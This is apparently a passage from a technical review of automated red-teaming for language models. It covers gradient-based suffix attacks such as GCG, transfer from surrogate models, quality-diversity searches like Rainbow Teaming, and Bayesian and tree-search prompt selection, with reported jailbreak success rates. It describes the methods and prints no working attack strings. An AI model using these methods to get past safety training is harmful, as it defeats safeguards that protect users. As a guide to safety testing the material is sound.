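Jones and colleagues compared the three methods by searching for prompts that made a model produce short toxic phrases word for word. They took the phrases from a public collection of online comments and used 68 one-token phrases, 332 two-token phrases and 592 three-token phrases. The models were GPT-2, with 762 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. They ran each method five times per phrase at each prompt length from two to eight tokens, and prompts could not contain words from the phrase.

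Every method failed more often than it succeeded on the three-token phrases. Some failures may have been unavoidable, because some phrases may have no prompt that makes the model produce them under greedy decoding. Jones and colleagues therefore calculated a normalised success rate, which counts only the phrases that at least one run of any method had reached. For example, if the methods together reached 40 out of 100 phrases, a method with a 20 percent success rate over all 100 would have a normalised rate of 50 percent.

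For three-token phrases on GPT-2, the normalised rates, averaged over prompt lengths, were 58 percent for ARCA, 29 percent for AutoPrompt and 4 percent for GBDA. Normalising does not change the ratio between methods, since they share a denominator, but it may overstate every method's success because it leaves out any phrase that a prompt could have produced but no method found.

A list of targets known to be reachable, compiled without the optimiser, would avoid this. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) uses brute force to find prompts that work, then runs the optimiser on the same set of possible prompts. If the optimiser finds nothing, the search has failed, because a solution is known to exist. This is feasible only when the tester can enumerate enough prompts to find one that works.

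ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt in the phrase test came from averaging the gradients. The target phrase was fixed, so the exact term had no effect on the ranking. In a second test, the output could also vary, and the search had to find a non-toxic prompt with a toxic continuation. ARCA reliably found examples on both models, while AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the exact term, which lets ARCA account for the tokens before the one it is changing. They scored toxicity token by token because the search had found text that the neural classifiers they tried scored incorrectly.

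Many of the prompts were gibberish. To get more natural ones, Jones and colleagues added a term that rewards prompts to which the model assigns high probability, and fixed the opening words. Successful searches were quick, averaging 11.5 seconds for a three-token phrase. But the models were small and lacked the safety training that newer chatbots receive.

Later in 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, presented Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to a request and adjusts the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. At each step, GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacements for every position in the string, draws a random batch of replacements from all the shortlists, computes the exact loss for each and keeps the best. AutoPrompt instead picks one position in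 advance and tries replacements only there.

With this change, GCG produced the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases on Vicuna, an open chatbot, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt and none for GBDA. Both GCG and AutoPrompt still change one token at a time, so they can get stuck when an improvement requires changing two tokens together. With a vocabulary of 48,262, there are about 2.3 billion pairs of replacements for any two positions, too many to check. Some newer versions of GCG replace several tokens at once, but they test only a small selection of the combinations.

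### Cost and reliability since 2023

Most of the computation in such a search goes to checking candidates. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) estimate that a forward pass takes about 2NL arithmetic operations for a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens, or 1.4 trillion for 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens. Their version of GCG checks 128 candidates at each step and counts the gradient as three more passes, so the gradient takes only about 2 percent of the computation for the two combined. By this count, faster gradients alone would save little computation. They could save memory, however, since a backward pass often needs two to four times as much memory as a forward pass, according to Wang and colleagues.

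The search takes especially large amounts of time and memory when a short piece of adversarial text sits inside a long document. Wang and colleagues reduced both with a program called FlashRT, which estimates the gradient from part of the document. When it checks a candidate, it recomputes only some tokens and reuses earlier results for the rest. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter model, the time fell from 46 minutes to 17 and memory from 165 to 54 gigabytes, and the success rate rose. Wang and colleagues add that researchers now use AI agents to evaluate and improve GCG-style methods.

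On many models, gradient search still performs worse than methods that need less computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests and compared it with a method that rewrites each request using one of eight fixed templates. They measured the average computation used per request by the time half the requests had succeeded.

| Model | GCG, trillion operations | Templates, trillion operations | GCG success in ten steps | Template success in ten steps |
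|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, while the templates needed less than three times as much. Ten steps is a short run for GCG, and longer runs might have narrowed the gap in success rates, but they would have needed even more computation. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models. In that study, judging answers by their opening words greatly overstated GCG's success compared with having GPT-4o judge the whole answer. GCG optimises the prompt to make a compliant opening more likely, but a model can begin by complying and then write nothing harmful.

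A tester cannot simply replace gradients with templates, because the two can rank models differently. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training lowered the success rate of templates from 86 to 83 percent, and that of a method in which another language model rewrites the prompt from 98 to 75 percent. But it raised the success rate of GCG, a gradient-based method, from 36 to 67 percent, a weakness that a tester using only natural-sounding prompts would have missed. They attribute the rise to the extra training having used natural-language attacks, whereas GCG searches among token strings that people would rarely write.

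Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their position paper calls discrete optimisation of prompts "close to random search" and argues that human experts still find worse cases than automated methods. The low agreement in *Faster-GCG* and the amount of compute GCG needs on larger models both fit this view. But gradients are sometimes informative. In the phrase test, ARCA and AutoPrompt checked the same number of candidates per update and differed only in how they used gradients to choose them, and ARCA succeeded twice as often. The evidence that Rando and colleagues cite dates mainly from 2023 and 2024, before recent reductions in the compute these searches need, though those reductions do not by themselves show that gradient-based methods now beat human experts.

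### Searching on a surrogate model

A black-box tester can't get gradients from the target model, but can run the search on an open model, called a surrogate, and try the resulting prompts on the target. A prompt that also works on the target is said to transfer.

Jones and colleagues tested this idea on 100 three-token prompts to which GPT-2 gave two-token toxic continuations. When they sent the prompts to GPT-3, the larger model produced the same first token for half of them and toxic output for 20. With so few prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of toxic output is about 13 to 29 percent.

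Zou and colleagues tried to make transfer more likely by optimising one string on many requests and several open models together. Success rates reached 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 percent on PaLM-2, but only 2.1 percent on Claude. The rates on OpenAI's models may be high partly because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. These figures are for 2023 models, which the companies have since replaced.

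A newer test by Ehghaghi and colleagues had less success. Strings optimised on a surrogate produced harmful answers from Qwen3-8B for 15 percent of requests. The rate rose over the first few optimisation steps and then levelled off. It is unclear how large the surrogate was, because the paper lists it as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results but as Tulu3-8B-DPO, a model about 16 times as large, in the description of the method. The search also stopped after ten steps, too few to show that the rate would stay level in a longer search.

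Testers can't easily predict which prompts will transfer. Ball and Hasrati (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations associated with refusing. Transfer success correlated strongly with how much the original request activated this direction, how far the added string pushed the activations away from it, and how much the string shifted them in other directions. Similarity in meaning between requests predicted transfer only weakly. Measuring activations requires white-box access, so a black-box tester could check these properties on the surrogate but not on the target.

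Even a low transfer rate can be enough to find one failure. If each prompt had an independent 20 percent chance of transferring, 14 prompts would give a 95 percent chance that at least one did. Prompts from the same search are often similar, though, so they tend to transfer or fail together, and a tester would usually need more than 14. Running separate searches on different surrogates and sampling several answers to each prompt from the target would help. If the failure exists only in the target model, however, there is no reason to expect the surrogate's gradients to lead towards it, and the tester has to work from the target's own answers.

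## How large prompt space is, and how testers narrow it

When neither gradients nor a surrogate model helps, a tester needs another way to choose prompts, because there are far too many to try them all. The difficulty of the search depends more on how many prompts produce harmful outputs, and whether those prompts have anything in common, than on the total number of prompts.

### Counting prompts

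GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A 20-token prompt can have any of them at each position, so the number of such prompts is

50,257²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

A computer that tested a billion prompts a second would need about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years to test every 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Even replacing a single token in one such prompt gives 20 × 50,256 = 1,005,120 other prompts, and replacing two gives about 480 billion.

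Most of these strings are gibberish, so the raw count overstates how hard the search is. As a rough guess, a writer has about 20 sensible choices for each token, which gives 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, readable prompts of this length. Many of these prompts mean the same thing and get similar answers, so the result for one helps predict the results for others. The prediction is unreliable, because rewording a request can change its elicitation probability by orders of magnitude.

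One failing prompt may also be all the tester needs. Suppose that n prompts out of a total of N fail and that the tester knows nothing about where they are. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of tests before the first failure, for any search that never repeats a prompt:

(N + 1)/(n + 1).

If one prompt in a million fails, a tester who samples prompts at random without repeats needs about a million tests on average to find a failure, whether the number of possible prompts, N, is 10²⁶ or 10⁹⁴. If only one prompt in the whole space fails, the average is about half of N, which is too many to run at either size.

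Longer inputs enlarge the space further. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100,000 tokens, and each has about five billion neighbours that differ by one token. In a conversation with 100 candidate messages at each turn, a tester can send 10 billion different sequences of messages over five turns, not counting the different answers the model might sample.

With agents, the tester doesn't write all of the input. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a search for prompts that make agents cause harm through their tools, and it evaluates the whole trajectory, including what the tools return. A harmful action may depend on a web page or file that the tester never saw, and a search that varies only the opening prompt doesn't control that text.

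### Why a search needs assumptions

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Let f be a function that gives every prompt a score, and let Y be the sequence of scores that a method sees in its first m tests. For any two methods a and b that never repeat a prompt,

Σ P(Y | f, m, a) = Σ P(Y | f, m, b),

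where each sum runs over every possible f. A method that beats random search on some of these functions must do worse than random search on others.

Suppose exactly one of four prompts fails, and each is equally likely to be the one. The failing prompt is then equally likely to come first, second, third or last in any order the tester chooses, so finding it takes 2.5 tests on average. Earlier results don't help the tester choose the next prompt, because ruling out one prompt leaves the others equally likely. Now suppose the tester believes that the failing prompt is one of two in particular and tries those first. The search takes 1.5 tests on average if the belief is right and 3.5 if it is wrong.

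The theorem assumes that scores could be spread over prompts in any way. Igel and Toussaint explain that the result holds for a narrower set of equally likely functions only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores of any function in it gives another function in it. Real problems rarely satisfy this. For example, if changing one token can alter a severity score by only a limited amount, most shuffles would exceed that limit. For a yes-or-no judge, the set is not closed if we assume that fewer failing prompts are isolated from each other than would be possible.

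Language models probably do have structure of this kind, so searching for their failures can still be worthwhile despite the theorem. But Wolpert and Macready warn that the existence of structure doesn't justify a particular search method. The tester has to know what the structure is and build it into the search. Every way of narrowing prompt space is a guess about where failures are, and a wrong guess can make the search slower than random testing or make some failures impossible to find.

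### Natural language and fixed pools

Requiring natural language removes nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ strings. A tester can have a language model write the prompts, or can penalise improbable text, as Jones and colleagues did with ARCA. The remaining prompts are closer to what users type.

Such a search cannot find failures that only strange token strings trigger. These can be important, as with the GCG strings that worked better on Qwen3-4B after extra safety training. Requiring natural prompts can also exclude text that is improbable but common in practice, such as pasted error logs, garbled characters or a mixture of languages. If the program measures naturalness with a language model, it may reject ordinary sentences in a language that the model handles poorly.

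A tester can narrow the space much further by collecting a fixed pool of prompts and searching only within it. If 9 prompts in a pool of 10,000 fail, finding the first takes about 1,000 tests on average when prompts are tested in random order, and fewer with a method that learns from earlier results. The pool is also small enough to test completely, which under greedy decoding would in principle show exactly which of its prompts fail.

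Searching a fixed pool of prompts can't find a failure that the pool doesn't contain. If one prompt in a million from the prompt distribution causes a failure, a random pool of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including one. In the other 99 percent of cases, a better search of the pool won't help, but a larger pool or newly written prompts might.

### Dividing the space into cells

Instead of excluding prompts, a tester can sort them into cells by topic and style, then look for the worst prompt in each. This spreads the search over different kinds of failure, where an ordinary optimiser might return many versions of the same one. The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It needs a score for each candidate and a rule that assigns each candidate to a cell in a grid, called the archive. It then works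 as follows:

1. Place some starting candidates in their cells.
2. Pick a stored candidate at random and make a changed copy.
3. Work out the copy's score and its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the candidate already there, which it replaces.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A mediocre candidate survives if it is the best in its cell, and a later change may turn it into a much better one for another cell.

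In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues applied this to chatbots. Their archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play. In each iteration, the program picked a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts worked poorly. A language model rewrote the prompt to fit the new category and then the new style, and the program discarded the result if its wording was too close to the original. If the prompt passed this check, the target model answered it, and a judge model compared that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program kept the prompt that produced the more harmful answer. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because a score with a fixed maximum cannot distinguish between prompts that have reached it.

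After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified the answers to about 92 percent of the stored prompts as unsafe for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The archive keeps only the most effective prompt that the search found for each cell, so these percentages are not failure rates. An automatic judge can also be wrong. In a related test on cyberattacks, one counted every stored prompt as successful, while human experts accepted 80 to 94 percent.

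Samvelyan and colleagues also tested the method's assumption that a prompt that works in one cell is a good starting point for another. The full method did better than both writing each prompt from scratch and changing prompts only within their own cells. Attacks on different topics and in different styles therefore seem to share something that a search can exploit.

The cells overlap, however, and slight variations of one effective prompt can fill many of them. When the researchers removed the filter for similar wording, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but a measure of shared wording among the prompts also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. A full archive may therefore reveal far fewer than 100 distinct weaknesses.

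Producing a specific harmful behaviour is also much harder than filling a cell for a broad category. The same approach generated 1,000 prompts for 100 behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark and tried each prompt four times. The benchmark's own classifier found successes for only 7 behaviours. Llama Guard, another safety classifier, found them for 41, so the result again depended heavily on the judge.

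Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 archives and tested it on 300 prompts from three others. This training cut the success rate of those 300 prompts from 92 to 0.3 percent. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39 percent of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. A tester who had used only the 300 fixed prompts would have concluded that the weakness was almost gone.

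Dividing the space this way makes two kinds of failure hard to find. A failure on a topic or in a style that nobody listed has no cell, so the search finds it only by accident. A rare failure inside a listed cell can also be missed, because the search tests only about 20 prompts per cell on average and each cell holds just one. Once an easy attack occupies the cell, a different attack replaces it only by producing a more harmful answer.

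Later methods address some of this. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt in a cell that scores above a threshold, so one cell can hold more than one kind of failure. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) and T-MAP still use risk categories and attack styles chosen in advance. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) divided prompts into 216 cells by strategy, encoding and length. Its search filled 36 cells, few of them after about the 20th of its 30 generations. The other 180 cells may contain no usable attacks, or this search may have been unable to produce them.

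Even if testers filled every cell of a grid, they would learn little about prompts that its categories do not distinguish. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own 5 × 5 grid, which it uses to test models that grade steps of reasoning. The grid sorts edits into five kinds and five sizes, and the coverage figure applies only to those categories, not to all possible failures.

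### Whether failures form connected regions

A grid is more useful if neighbouring cells tend to fail together, because testers can then use one failure to guess where others are. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) claim in *Manifold of Failure* that language models fail this way. They describe failures as "behavioral attraction basins", extended regions in which varied prompts lead to similar harmful answers, rather than as isolated points.

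The researchers sorted prompts into a 25 × 25 grid. One axis runs from a direct request to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one, and the other from no claim of authority to the persona of an administrator or expert. GPT-5-Mini placed each prompt between 0 and 1 on both axes. For each of three target models, the search algorithm MAP-Elites started with 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 iterations. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the prompt's severity score. A basin is a connected region of cells with severity scores above 0.5.

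| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, out of 625 | 394 | 227 | 452 |
| Cells scoring above 0.5 | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Share of filled cells above 0.5 | 93.9% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

One large basin covers almost all of Llama-3-8B's map. GPT-OSS-20B's failing cells are mixed with safe ones and lie mostly among direct requests with low to moderate authority and along the edge with the highest authority. All three models were tested with the same grid and judges, so the large differences in how much they fail probably come from the models themselves.

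The evidence that failures are connected is weaker. Neighbouring cells hold prompts that GPT-5-Mini rated similarly for indirectness and authority, but the prompts may have few words in common. Munshi and colleagues say that their claims about continuity concern the grid and sentence embeddings, not the number of tokens that differ. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) similarly point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites solutions that are well spread over the map need not be well spread in the underlying search space. A tester therefore can't infer from a basin on the map that changing a few words will preserve a failure.

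The maps also show only the worst prompt found in each cell, which can make scattered failures look like a solid region. In the Llama-3-8B run, 15,000 iterations over 394 filled cells averaged about 38 prompts per cell. If a prompt in any cell had the same 7 percent chance of failing, a cell with 38 prompts would contain at least one failure 94 percent of the time, which is about the share that Munshi and colleagues found. A map of maximum scores therefore can't rule out scattered failures, though this calculation doesn't show that they produced the result.

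The search method also affects the shape. Half of MAP-Elites' changes moved a prompt along one of the axes, so neighbouring cells often contain variants of the same prompt. Many of the cells it left blank were reachable, since PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack, filled 395 cells for GPT-OSS-20B with the same budget, though only 73 of them were failing. At least one figure in the comparison must be wrong, because GCG's reported coverage of Llama-3-8B amounts to 45 cells, but the same table lists 173 failing ones.

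Some of the finer structure may come from GPT-5-Mini, the model that rated the prompts to place them on the maps. All the maps have horizontal bands where scores change abruptly at certain levels of authority, which Munshi and colleagues interpret as thresholds in how the target models recognise authority. But if GPT-5-Mini usually gave ratings in steps of 0.05, four of the 25 rows would get almost no prompts, including those just below 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. The low-scoring bands for Llama-3-8B are close to these rows, at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Rating the same prompts with a different model would show whether the bands stay in the same places.

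The number of failures testers find also depends on the judge that scores the outputs. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their severity score with a toxicity classifier's score, the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288 for Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B, while the number of filled cells hardly changed. The classifier tends to miss harm in a neutral or technical tone, such as misinformation or help with hacking.

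The scoring formula may also explain why GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues take as a sign of stronger alignment. They list equal weights for the judges' yes-or-no votes and their probabilities, so an answer that both judges vote safe cannot score above 0.5, whatever probability they give. If this explains the ceiling, the judges never voted an answer unsafe, which is still a good result for GPT-5-Mini. But its mean score of 0.47 would not mean that its answers were nearly half as harmful as possible.

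Munshi and colleagues also argue that basins survive defences that rewrite or filter prompts before they reach Llama-3-8B. With a rewriter that follows safety principles, 91.5 percent of filled cells failed, compared with 93.9 percent without it. However, the number of filled cells fell from 394 to about 117, so the number of failing cells dropped from 370 to about 107. Only 27 percent of the cells that failed without the rewriter still failed with it.

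For some models, the map can change a lot between runs. In shorter tests with 3,000 queries and three runs per model, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 128 failing cells with a standard deviation of 84, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 85 with a standard deviation of 1.2. A better test of whether failures are connected would draw many new prompts for each cell and record the share that fail. If the basins are real, neighbouring cells should have more similar failure rates than they would if the rates were shuffled across the grid, and this should still be true with a different judge and a different model placing the prompts.

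## Choosing the next prompt from earlier results

A tester with black-box access can still learn from the target model's earlier answers. If one answer came close to being harmful, similar prompts may be worth trying next. If ten prompts on a topic got harmless answers, an eleventh is probably less promising than a prompt on a new topic. Cell-based search makes rough use of earlier results by building on the best prompt in each cell. Bayesian optimisation predicts a severity score for every untested prompt, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and uses both to choose the next test.

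### Predicting scores from similar prompts

A separate language model first turns each prompt into an embedding, in this case one list of numbers for the whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A Gaussian process then treats the scores of all prompts as jointly normally distributed, with a covariance k(x, x′) that grows as the embeddings of x and x′ get closer. Let X be the tested prompts, y their scores, K the table of covariances between them, and μ the score expected before any test. For an untested prompt x, the predicted score and its variance are

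m(x) = μ + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

A test that scores higher than expected raises the predictions for similar prompts and barely affects distant ones. The variance falls near every tested prompt, whatever its score. (If scores are noisy, the program adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.)

These formulas show why the judge has to return a graded score. If the judge labels every answer "safe", all the scores in y are equal, the fitted μ equals them, and m(x) is the same for every prompt. The program can still avoid prompts that resemble those it has tested, but the scores don't help it choose between unexplored regions. A graded score helps if it rises before an answer becomes harmful. If a model refuses every request in nearly the same words, even graded scores give little guidance, because the small differences between them may be errors by the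 judge.

### Bayesian red teaming step by step

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, applied this idea to chatbots. Their judge gives scores from −1 to 1 and counts anything above 0 as offensive. The basic version searches a fixed pool of prompts:

1. Compute an embedding for every prompt in the pool.
2. Send 50 random prompts to the target model and score the answers.
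3. Fit the Gaussian process to the scores so far.
4. Compute the expected improvement of every untested prompt.
5. Take the 200 prompts with the highest values and choose a varied batch of ten from them.
6. Send the batch, score the answers and adjust the weight given to variety.
7. Return to step 3 until the query budget runs out.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a prompt's score r(x) would exceed a reference score b, counting any score below b as zero improvement:

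EI(x) = E[max(r(x) − b, 0)] = (m − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (m − b)/σ.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. In standard Bayesian optimisation, b is the best score so far. Suppose that no answer has yet been harmful, that b is −0.2, and that three prompts remain:

| Prompt | Predicted score m | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement |
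|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| B | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.079 |
| C | −0.90 | 0.40 | 0.006 |

Prompt A has the highest predicted score, but it will almost certainly score about the same as prompts already tested. Prompt B has a 31 percent chance of beating −0.2 and could beat it by a wide margin, so the program tests B.

Suppose B's answer scores 0.4, which is a failure, and the scores of B and C have a correlation of 0.8. B scored 0.8 higher than predicted, so the prediction for C rises by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, to −0.26, and its uncertainty falls to 0.24. The standard method would now set b to 0.4, and C's expected improvement would be only 0.0002, because only scores above b count as improvement. But a tester looking for many failures doesn't need each one to be worse than the last. Lee and colleagues therefore cap the scores used for the reference at 0, the threshold for an offensive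 answer. With b at 0, C's expected improvement is 0.017, and the program tests it next.

The program might keep testing prompts similar to B. To encourage variety, Lee and colleagues subtract a penalty λg(x) from each score, where g(x) measures how much wording a prompt shares with the failing prompts found so far. They apply the same penalty when computing the reference. After each batch, the program raises λ by 1 percent if the failing prompts share more wording than the tester allows, and lowers it if they share clearly less.

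The batch also has to be varied, since the program chooses all ten prompts before seeing any of their answers. It adds prompts one at a time to maximise the determinant of the covariance matrix of their predicted scores. For two prompts with equal uncertainty σ and correlation c, the determinant is σ⁴(1 − c²), so a pair with a correlation of 0.95 has about a tenth of the determinant of an uncorrelated pair. Both methods make the prompts more varied, but prompts with different wording can still expose the same weakness.

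### Results from 2023

Lee and colleagues ran their main test on BlenderBot-3B, an early open chatbot, with 20,000 queries for each of five pools of prompts. Two pools came from language models (Bloom and OPT-66B) and three from collections of dialogue. The table shows the percentage of queries that produced an offensive answer. "Sorting" means testing the prompts whose own text the classifier rated most offensive, which requires no earlier answers from the chatbot.

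| Pool | Prompts in pool | Random | Bayesian | Sorting | Bayesian, with prompt offensiveness added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

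The Bayesian search found 2 to 13 times as many failures as random choice, but simple sorting did better than the basic Bayesian search on three of the five pools. Many of these failures were offensive replies to offensive prompts, which a tester could have found without learning from the answers.

The Bayesian search is more useful when the prompts look harmless. Lee and colleagues removed the prompts that the classifier rated offensive and repeated the test. On the Bloom pool, the success rate was 0.6 percent for random choice, 3.1 percent for sorting and 6.4 percent for the Bayesian search with the offensiveness feature. On ConvAI2, though, sorting and the Bayesian search both reached 3.4 percent.

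With 5,000 queries, the basic search also raised the success rate on two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, from 36 to 76 percent on one and from 11 to 40 percent on the other. All these models are several generations old, and none of the failures was rare. Even at the lowest failure rate for random prompts in the main test, 0.8 percent, 20,000 prompts would produce about 160 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, they would produce 0.02 on average, so a search would have to rely on near misses.

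A search guided by a judge's score can also drift towards prompts that the judge scores wrongly. Lee and colleagues asked human raters to check 500 tests from a version of their method that edits prompts. The classifier had flagged 224 of the answers, and a majority of raters agreed on 131 of these, or 58 percent. That is a high rate of false alarms, but agreement was even lower, at 38 and 28 percent, for two methods that generate prompts with a language model. The raters judged 186 of the 500 answers offensive in total, compared with 48 for each of the other two methods, so the editing method's advantage did not come only from exploiting the classifier's errors.

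### Where the predictions break down

A fixed pool limits how many failures the search can find. If 1.1 percent of ConvAI2's 116,000 prompts fail, the pool has about 1,300 failing prompts. The basic search found about 860 of them, or two-thirds, for a success rate of 4.3 percent. A perfect search could have raised that rate to only about 6.4 percent.

To get past this limit, Lee and colleagues let the program replace up to three words in each prompt. The program uses one Gaussian process to predict which prompts are worth editing and another to choose the replacement words. On ConvAI2, this raised the success rate to 44 percent. But the edited prompts stay close to those in the pool, so the method can't find a failure that needs a quite different prompt.

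The embeddings are another weakness, because they place prompts with similar meanings close together even when the model responds to them very differently. In the rewording tests by Angell and colleagues, for example, a request and its most dangerous rewording would probably have similar embeddings. A harmless answer to the request would then lower the predicted score of the rewording, and the search would tend to avoid it.

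Information about the answer can help separate different kinds of failure, but it doesn't exist until the model responds. Before a query, the program can use only features of the prompt, such as its topic, format or offensiveness, and the tester has to guess which of these matter.

The number of dimensions also makes prediction harder. Lee and colleagues used embeddings with 768 dimensions, and their Gaussian process fits a separate length scale for each, which determines how quickly similarity falls with distance in that dimension. At the start, it has only 50 scores from which to fit them all. Testing every combination of just two levels per dimension would take 1,024 points in ten dimensions and about 10²³¹ in 768. Real prompts occupy a small part of the space, so the task is easier than this suggests, but most untested prompts may still be too far from any tested one for a useful prediction.

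Collecting more results doesn't fully solve the problem, because the time needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of results. Lee and colleagues therefore fit the process to at most 1,000 earlier results, chosen to be spread out.

### Starting with more information

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) reduced each embedding from 768 to ten dimensions. Their program combines texts from a public collection into instructions for a language model that writes the test prompts. There are more than eight trillion combinations, so in each trial a small neural network predicts a distribution of possible scores for each of 500 random ones. The program draws one score from each distribution and uses the combination with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, can choose a combination with an uncertain score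 even if its average prediction is low.

Over 10,000 trials, choosing combinations based on earlier results succeeded 57 percent of the time on Mistral-7B, compared with 25 percent for choosing at random. On Llama-3-70B, it raised the rate from 9 to 45 percent. A version that explored more widely reached 36 percent on Mistral-7B and 16 percent on Llama-3-70B. Embeddings reduced to ten dimensions were evidently enough to predict many successes, but the reduction can also discard the distinction that a rare failure depends on.

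Results from other models can help choose prompts before the target has answered any. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets the Gaussian process's starting predictions from earlier models' scores on the same test items. If earlier models tended to fail two items together, the target's failure on one raises the prediction for the other. The program then looks for the whole region where the severity score exceeds a threshold, rather than a single worst case. The paper reports failure detection rates about two to five times those of other methods that write tests with a language model.

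Scores from earlier models can also mislead the search. Huang and colleagues warn that the approach fails when the target behaves unlike the models that supplied the scores. To reduce this risk, their program groups models with similar patterns of results, uses only the target's group, and gives no performance estimate if that group contains fewer than three models. But if the target fails in a way that no earlier model did, the earlier scores contain no sign of it and could steer the search elsewhere.

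Using predictions to choose tests can also make an estimated error rate more precise. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), this reduced the estimation error by a median of 32 percent compared with choosing tests at random. The goal was to measure average performance, and finding rare failures may require quite different tests.

### Dividing the budget with tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can choose prompts without a Gaussian process. It records which branches of a tree have produced failures and divides later tests between those branches and ones it has rarely tried. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for questions that language models answer wrongly. The errors are factual, reasoning and coding mistakes on questions with checkable answers, and most are not what safety testers mean by harmful outputs.

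Each node in ProbeLLM's tree is a question that the target has already answered. One half of the tree is for finding new topics. The program groups earlier questions by their embeddings, takes one example from each group and asks a language model for a question unlike any of these examples. The other half is for variations on a known question, such as changing a name or a quantity. In both halves, the model writing the question can use web search and run code to establish the correct answer.

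To decide where to go next, the program gives each branch v below a node u the score

UCB(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u)/N(v)),

where N counts the tests made through a node or branch and E counts the failures among them. The first term favours branches with a high failure rate, and the second favours those with few tests. The tester sets the balance through β. The program follows the branch with the highest score, asks a new question there and updates the counts along the path. It uses the same rule to choose between new topics and known weaknesses.

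Suppose β is 1 and one branch has produced eight failures in 20 tests, while another has produced none in three. Their scores are 0.80 and 1.02, so the program tries the second branch. If that branch produces three more correct answers, its score falls to 0.74 and the program returns to the first. But if neither branch has produced a failure, the first term is zero for both, so the program only evens out the number of tests.

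ProbeLLM avoids starting with no known failures by first running ordinary benchmark questions until it finds some errors. That works for common mistakes, but a tester looking for a one-in-a-million failure may never find a first example. The tester would then need to guide the search tree with a graded severity score instead of the failure count.

Huang and colleagues allowed ProbeLLM 100 tests on each of five benchmarks for 12 models. The models got between 31 and 90 percent of the new questions wrong, but ProbeLLM had chosen these questions to cause errors. Human reviewers accepted about 94 percent of a sample of the reference answers, so some of the answers counted as errors were probably correct.

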